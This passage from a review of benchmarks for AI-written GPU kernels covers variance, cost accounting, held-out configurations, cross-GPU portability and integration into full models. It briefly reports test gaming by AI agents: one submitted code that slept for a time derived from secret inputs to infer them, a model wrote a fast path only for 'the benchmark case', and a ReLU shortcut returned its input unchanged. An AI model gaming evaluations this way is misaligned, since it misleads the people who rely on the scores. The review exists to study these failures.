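The performance toolkit made agents cheaper to run but not measurably faster, and they solved about as many tasks with or without it. The evidence is too weak to rank agent software, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The combined estimate for the alternatives to Claude Code is 1.14, with a 95% interval of 0.94 to 1.38.

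Results also vary widely between identical runs. Budanaz and colleagues ran identical set-ups 20 times on four kernels. On one kernel, Qwen3.8-27B used four different algorithms, and its speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100. Results varied much less on another kernel, whose PyTorch baseline already ran in parallel. They estimate that a comparison with one run on each of 40 kernels can detect a speed difference only if the speeds differ by a factor of at least 1.3 to 2. Many inconclusive results could therefore hide a useful improvement of 10% or 20%.

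The benchmark also limits what an agent can learn about the test from feedback. The score tool and the final grade use different secret inputs, so a kernel fitted to the first set should fail on the second. One agent submitted code that slept for a time calculated from the secret inputs, so that it could work them out from the reported speed. This didn't help, because the final grade used new inputs.

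### How to count the budget

The number of attempts is a poor measure of cost, because one agent session may contain hundreds of commands. Tokens are better, but researchers count them differently. Agent software usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, and providers charge less for the repeated part, called cached input. Budanaz and colleagues therefore calculate

$$C = w_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{cache}}T_{\text{cache}} + w_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}$$

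where each T is a number of tokens (new input, cached input and output) and each w is the weight given to it. Suppose a session has 100,000 new input tokens, 900,000 cached ones and 50,000 output tokens. Its cost is 1,050,000 if every token counts fully, 240,000 if cached tokens count a tenth, and 150,000 if they count nothing.

The price assigned to cached tokens can change a conclusion. With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent software OpenHands and Claude Code cost about the same when cached tokens were free, but Claude Code cost 2.34 times as much when they were counted at full price. Publishing the three token counts lets readers apply their own prices. A proposal for an independent kernel benchmark on the funding site Manifund also includes reporting tokens, because a 15-fold speedup that took 800,000 tokens is a different claim from one that took 100,000.

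### How much older scores understate current models

METR's study gives the clearest estimate of how much a larger budget and a better agent helped the models of early 2025. With both, largely the same models as in the original KernelBench experiment saved about nine times as much running time. Some of the increase came from changes to the tasks, so the factor isn't exact, but the original scores were far below what those models could do.

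Reported scores on Level 3 tasks have risen since the original experiment, in which DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch on 2% of them with one attempt per task. Wizwand's *Kernel Generation on KernelBench Level 3 (Hard)*, a collection of published results, lists a fast_1 of 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, using a framework called Kernel-Smith. Both the model and the set-up changed, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

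GPT-5.5's average of 0.88 in *KernelBench-Verified* came from attempts without feedback, so it isn't the limit of what current AI can do. Long agent sessions in *JustGoal* produced much better results, but we can't use them to estimate how much GPT-5.5's score would improve in such a session, because the models, tasks and baselines were all different. A direct estimate would require the newest models to attempt the same tasks both with a single prompt and in a long agent session.

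Developers also publish optimisation results in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Data Science Dojo reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 sped up the training of a small AI model by a factor of 69.61. This is evidence of strong optimisation ability, but the figure isn't comparable with the speedup of a single kernel because the task was to speed up training as a whole.

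## Whether scores carry over to other inputs, GPUs and real systems

A kernel's score comes from a few inputs on one GPU, usually with the kernel running by itself. Users may have different inputs or a different GPU, and they normally run the kernel as a small part of a larger program. Any of these differences can shrink a speedup or break a kernel that passed its tests.

### Configurations held back from the search

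Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested optimised kernels on task configurations, such as data sizes or algorithm parameters, that were not used during optimisation. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the kernels in Metal, Apple's GPU language, for 10 tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. All the kernels ran on one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro.

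The model began each task with a working kernel and had 10 to 15 rounds to improve it:

```
repeat for each round:
    the model rewrites the best kernel so far
    the harness tests and times it on the known configurations
    if its score is higher, it becomes the best kernel so far
    the model receives the measurements
run the final kernel once on the held-out configuration
```

Fifty-three of the final kernels were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the known configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of these (30%) lost their advantage. Ten were slower than the starting kernel, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the starting speed. With so few kernels, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% rate is about 20% to 44%, and the rate may be different for CUDA kernels on NVIDIA GPUs.

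Gallego examined the code of all 16 and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Kernels | Example | Speedup, known | Speedup, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning that helps only the known configurations | 9 | A Fourier transform with a fast method for size 32 and a very slow one for other sizes | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Wrong code for other configurations | 2 | A cryptographic kernel with an incorrect constant | 36.5 | Wrong answer |
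| A method that suits only the known data | 3 | A kernel designed for evenly spread data, tested on uneven data | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | A wave simulation that already ran at 97% of the hardware limit | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Nothing was wrong with the two kernels in the last row, so 14 of 53 (26%) is a fairer estimate of how often the optimisation fitted the benchmark too closely.

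In one cryptographic task, a parameter called the degree was 2 in every known configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and a slow path for all other degrees. The kernel's speedup was 8.14 on the known configurations and 0.90 at degree 3. The instructions had required general code and prohibited building configuration values in as constants. The kernel did not violate the prohibition, because it read the degree at run time and then chose a path.

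Another Opus kernel, which contained no such choice, sped up a multiplication routine by giving each thread a small table of values. The known configuration used three copies of the routine per thread, but the held-out one used fifteen. Those needed more registers than were available, and the speedup fell from 2.10 to 0.34. Gallego groups this kernel with the explicit fast paths, but it looks more like ordinary tuning with an unmeasured side effect, which a reviewer searching the code for suspicious conditions would miss.

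Some of the successes were also doubtful. Three of the cryptographic task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the experiment, four such special code paths disappeared. One GPT-5.5 kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31x to 0.68x, but the overall share of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed.

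The paper also proves a limit on how much the measurements made during a search can guarantee. Suppose a harness draws N configurations at random, scores lie in a range of width B, and the model receives k bits of feedback in total. With 95% confidence, the final kernel's true average score is no more than r below its measured score, where

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2N}}$$

Ten rounds that reveal only whether each kernel was better give 10 bits of information. With three configurations, r is 1.33B, which is wider than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 configurations. This is a worst case, and most of the kernels did carry over, but it shows why a harness needs a test that the search never uses.

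### When specialisation is legitimate

Writing a kernel for one input size can be good engineering. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel that fuses several operations and loops over exactly 64 channels. Because that number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 iterations and keep more values in registers. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, but on an input with more than 64 channels it would skip the extra ones without reporting an error.

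KernelBench fixes the number of channels at 64, so this kernel does what its task requires. The ReLU shortcut described earlier, which returned its input unchanged, also checked for one particular size, but it gave wrong answers for negative numbers even at that size. A specialised kernel is legitimate if it gives the right answer for every permitted value at every size it is meant to handle. To be safe in a larger program, it should also check the input's size and pass inputs of other sizes to general code.

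Gallego's tasks required general code, so a slow or broken path for other configurations counted as a failure. Writing separate code for each configuration can be acceptable, though. For one hash function, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a version for each of the three permitted sizes and tuned all three equally. Its held-out speedup of 1.06 was genuine.

The choice of held-out sizes also affects whether a test detects specialised kernels. Tests on two of the physics simulations revealed them because the held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 wide, and the models had written fast paths for powers of two. A held-out width of 512 might have missed the problem. These failures matter to a library developer but not to a user who needs only one size.

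### From one GPU to another

For KernelBenchX, Wang and colleagues ran the correct kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs, the RTX 5090, RTX 4090, A100, H20, H800 and L20. They measured each kernel's speedup over PyTorch, timing PyTorch separately on each GPU, and divided the kernel's highest speedup by its lowest. The median ratio was 2.15, the mean was 2.73 and the largest was 21.4. At the median ratio, a kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on its best GPU runs 0.7 times as fast as PyTorch on its worst.

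The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20, so testing on only one of these GPUs would not show whether most correct kernels are at least as fast as PyTorch on the other.

Comparing the highest and lowest of six measurements exaggerates random error, but timing errors of a few percent would make the highest only about 1.1 times the lowest. Real differences between GPUs must therefore explain most of the variation. A task can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another, and the best tile size depends on how much shared memory each SM has.

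Wang and colleagues conclude that the kernels are often specific to certain hardware. This is only part of the explanation, because PyTorch's own kernels also suit some GPUs better than others. A generated kernel could use every GPU equally well and still have a low speedup on GPUs where PyTorch is well tuned. Comparing each kernel's speed with the hardware limit on every GPU would separate the two effects.

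Averages can hide differences between GPUs. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared its reference code for 46 model architectures, which was not written by the agents the benchmark tests, with standard production software. On average, the reference code processed 1.22 times as much work per second on a B200 and 1.19 times as much on an H200. But for Mamba, a language model that doesn't use the Transformer design, the ratio was 2.10 on the B200 and 1.08 on the H200.

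Software updates also affect some GPUs more than others. Between two releases of vLLM 127 days apart, the throughput of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by a factor of 2.8 on the B200 and 1.04 on the H200. On a B200, code that ran this model twice as fast as the old release would be slower than the new release.

Correctness seems to carry over to other GPUs better than speed does. The fuzzing tests in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* gave the same pass or fail results on all five GPUs, but the planted bugs were mostly wrong formulas and padding errors, which don't depend on timing. A bug that does, such as a missing barrier, could make a kernel fail on one GPU and pass on another.

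### How much of a program a kernel can speed up

A faster kernel shortens only its own part of a program. Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, and Agarwal and colleagues apply it to generated kernels. If operation i takes a share s of the running time and its speedup is σ, then

$$\text{share of time saved} = \sum_i s_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Their median speedup was 1.235. Speeding up an operation that takes 3% of the running time by that much saves 0.03 × (1 − 1/1.235), or about 0.6% of the total. For an operation that takes 40%, the saving is 7.6% (the paper gives 9%, which doesn't follow from the formula). However fast the kernel is, the saving can't exceed the operation's original share of the running time.

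Agarwal and colleagues measured where the time goes in seven workloads on A100 GPUs. They classed matrix multiplications from cuBLAS, convolutions from cuDNN, and FlashAttention as already optimal. They classed most other computation, such as normalization, softmax and table lookups, as open to improvement. Most of the remaining time went to copying and rearranging data and, in language model training, to updating the model's parameters.

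| Workload | Already optimal | Open to improvement | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Qwen language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Qwen language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image model, in use | 36.8% | 46.1% | Not given |
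| ResNet-50 image model, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | Not given |
| DLRM recommender, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

Less of the larger language model's running time is open to improvement because large matrix multiplications take up most of it. Four cuBLAS kernels account for 82.8% of that time. In the recommender, one table-lookup kernel accounts for 37.4% of the running time.

The projected savings are less solid than the profiles because the team never put the generated kernels into these programs. It calculated the savings by multiplying the share open to improvement by the share of tasks on which a model beat the baseline, and then by the fraction of time saved at the median speedup. GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on 5 of 12 recommender tasks, with a median speedup of 1.552, so the share open to improvement is multiplied by 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 0.148.

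The paper also applies this factor to the language models, though it comes from recommender tasks. The projection for the 70-billion-parameter model falls from 1.32% to about 0.6% with the KernelBench figures the team first used (37.0% and 1.235).

The calculation also treats all operations as equally likely to improve. For the recommender, the saving depends almost entirely on the large table-lookup kernel. A speedup of 1.552 on that kernel alone would save 13% of the running time. If the existing kernel can't be beaten, only the remaining 21% of the running time can be improved.

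A more serious problem is that the projections rest on the assumption that nobody can beat the tuned libraries. The team confirmed three speedups on convolutions, and the newer coding agents discussed earlier beat human-maintained libraries on most of the operations they tried. If better kernels sped up the "already optimal" part of the 70-billion-parameter model by only 5%, they would save about 4% of its running time, three times the total projected saving. The projections are useful estimates for kernels that don't replace library code, but they aren't upper limits.

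### Generated kernels inside complete models

Oliaro and colleagues put generated kernels into complete models. Their benchmark has 384 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole models, drawn from 47 model architectures. Each task uses the same interface as the corresponding part of the production software, and the baseline is the kernel that ships with that software.

Five agents wrote kernels for 133 operations from 11 models, using a B200. Dr. Kernel is a small model trained to write Triton. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5, and Codex ran GPT-5.6. KDA and AKO are more elaborate systems built around Claude Opus 5, and KDA also has a GPT model review the code. Oliaro and colleagues then swapped in every generated kernel that was correct and at least as fast as the production kernel, and ran the models on real requests. If a model failed, they removed the faulty kernels one by one until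 it worked or they reached a limit on attempts.

| Agent | Speedup on single layers | Models that worked with all kernels | Models that worked after removals | Speedup of those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48 | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15 |
| Claude Code | 4.74 | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09 |
| KDA | 3.05 | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13 |
| Codex | 2.92 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98 |

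In a second set of kernels, the agents built larger pieces on top of smaller ones they had already finished. This set did slightly better, with the highest average speedup rising to 1.25. Across both sets, only 22 of 110 combinations of agent and model worked without removals.

Where the team identified a cause, 86% of the removed kernels had either conflicted with the compiler or crashed on sizes that the isolated test never used, problems that had little to do with the mathematics. For example, torch.compile couldn't process some kernels that called C++ code directly. Another 11% ran but gave wrong results. Some sets of kernels passed every isolated test but still made an image generator produce only texture.

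Kernels can also fail in combination. Of 71 winning kernels for whole layers, 26 stopped giving correct results once the same agent's smaller kernels were active inside them. Each had passed when run with only production code around it.

The agents could test their kernels in isolation but not inside the complete models. Many crashes gave a clear error message, so an agent with access to the whole system could probably have fixed them. The 22 in 110 figure measures how often unmodified kernels work when someone else installs them, which is a harder test than most programmers' code has to pass.

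Isolated scores were also a poor guide to how the agents ranked overall. In isolation, Claude Code equalled or beat KDA on correctness and speed at every size of task. But KDA got 1.11 on the benchmark's overall score, which multiplies average speedup, correctness and the share of models that worked, while Claude Code got 0.35. Nearly all of the difference comes from reliability. The overall score tends to penalize agents that replace more kernels, because each replacement is another chance to break a model. Changing nothing would score about 1, which is better than every agent except KDA.

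Synthetic inputs can also be misleading. Some language models have layers made up of many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In the first such layer of one Qwen model, only 4 of the 16 busiest experts were the same for random tokens as for real user requests. A kernel tuned on random tokens would therefore be optimized for the wrong distribution of work across experts.

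### Where whole models became faster

In the same experiment, generated kernels made some models faster. YOLOv10, which detects objects in images, ran up to 2.2 times as fast, OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, up to 1.7 times, and GLA, a language model whose form of attention needs less computation, up to 1.5 times. As Amdahl's relation predicts, the largest gains came where the rewritten kernels had taken most of the running time. The tests were benchmark runs with real workloads, not services with paying users, but the baseline was production software and the evaluators hadn't built the agents.

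The four other text-only language models, which included Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, stayed within about 6% of their original speed. These models depend heavily on tuned libraries, so the result fits the small savings that Agarwal and colleagues projected. But KDA's kernels increased both the throughput and the response speed of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model for text and images, by 14%. That would be a substantial saving for a company that runs such a model on hundreds of GPUs.

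Kernels that were faster in isolation sometimes slowed down the full model. Each kernel that Codex wrote for GLA was at least as fast as the production kernel in isolation, but together they cut the model's throughput to 0.74 times the original. One possible reason is that a compiler can't fuse its own operations with a custom kernel whose internals it can't analyze.

### Replacing code in AI frameworks

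*RealisticTritonBench* takes its 31 tasks from changes that developers accepted into PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving language models. An agent reads a description of the change and writes the Triton code. The harness runs the framework's unit tests, which check the kernel's results, and then measures the accuracy and response time of a complete language model. The baseline is the human-written kernel that the developers accepted.

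In the paper, five model set-ups attempted each task, for a total of 155 attempts. Of these, 67 (43.23%) passed the unit tests, though the paper describes them as passing all correctness checks. The new kernel reduced accuracy or speed in 39 attempts, which is 25.16% of all 155, not of the 67. Only 29 attempts (18.71%) passed the unit tests, kept the model's accuracy and stayed within 2% of the human version's speed, so more than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests failed a later check.

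The success rate was 31% for changing what an existing kernel does, 23% for optimising one, and 5% for writing a new one.

A kernel that passes isolated tests can still make a model less accurate. In one case, a generated kernel split a long sum among several blocks and combined the parts with atomic additions, so the order of the additions varied from run to run. It also rounded the partial sums differently from the original. Each error was tiny and the kernel passed its unit tests, but the language model used it in dozens of layers for thousands of tokens, and the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell. Whether the error was acceptable depended on how the model used the result, so no tolerance for the kernel alone could have settled it.

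The accuracy test may be too strict because it requires that the model's benchmark score not drop. Without a margin for chance, this rule would reject about half of all harmless changes in rounding, so some of the 39 kernels may not have made the model less accurate.

Whole-system tests are also harder to cheat. In *RealisticTritonBench*, a separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the answer. If a kernel hides work on another stream, that work either adds to the measured time or finishes too late and makes the answer wrong.

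### Peak memory

Most kernel benchmarks don't measure how much memory a kernel needs. Zhang and colleagues recorded peak memory, the largest amount of main GPU memory allocated at once during a run. They found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had a higher peak than PyTorch.

The results got worse as the tasks grew. GPT-5.5's code used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations, 64% of the short sequences and 36% of the complete networks. On the complete networks, its average peak memory use was about 14% higher than PyTorch's.

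Fusion usually lowers peak memory use because the program no longer stores intermediate results. GPT-5.5's fused GELU kernel, which had a speedup of 8.52, needed 48% of PyTorch's memory. Extra copies raise the peak. Gemini 3 Flash's slow network with reordered weights needed 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch.

A faster kernel that uses more memory may not speed up a real system. A language model server uses spare memory to handle more requests at once, so a kernel that takes some of that memory can reduce the number of requests served. If the GPU's memory is nearly full, the program may not run at all. But a higher memory peak in an isolated test doesn't always matter, because the program's overall peak stays the same if another operation already needs more memory than the new kernel.
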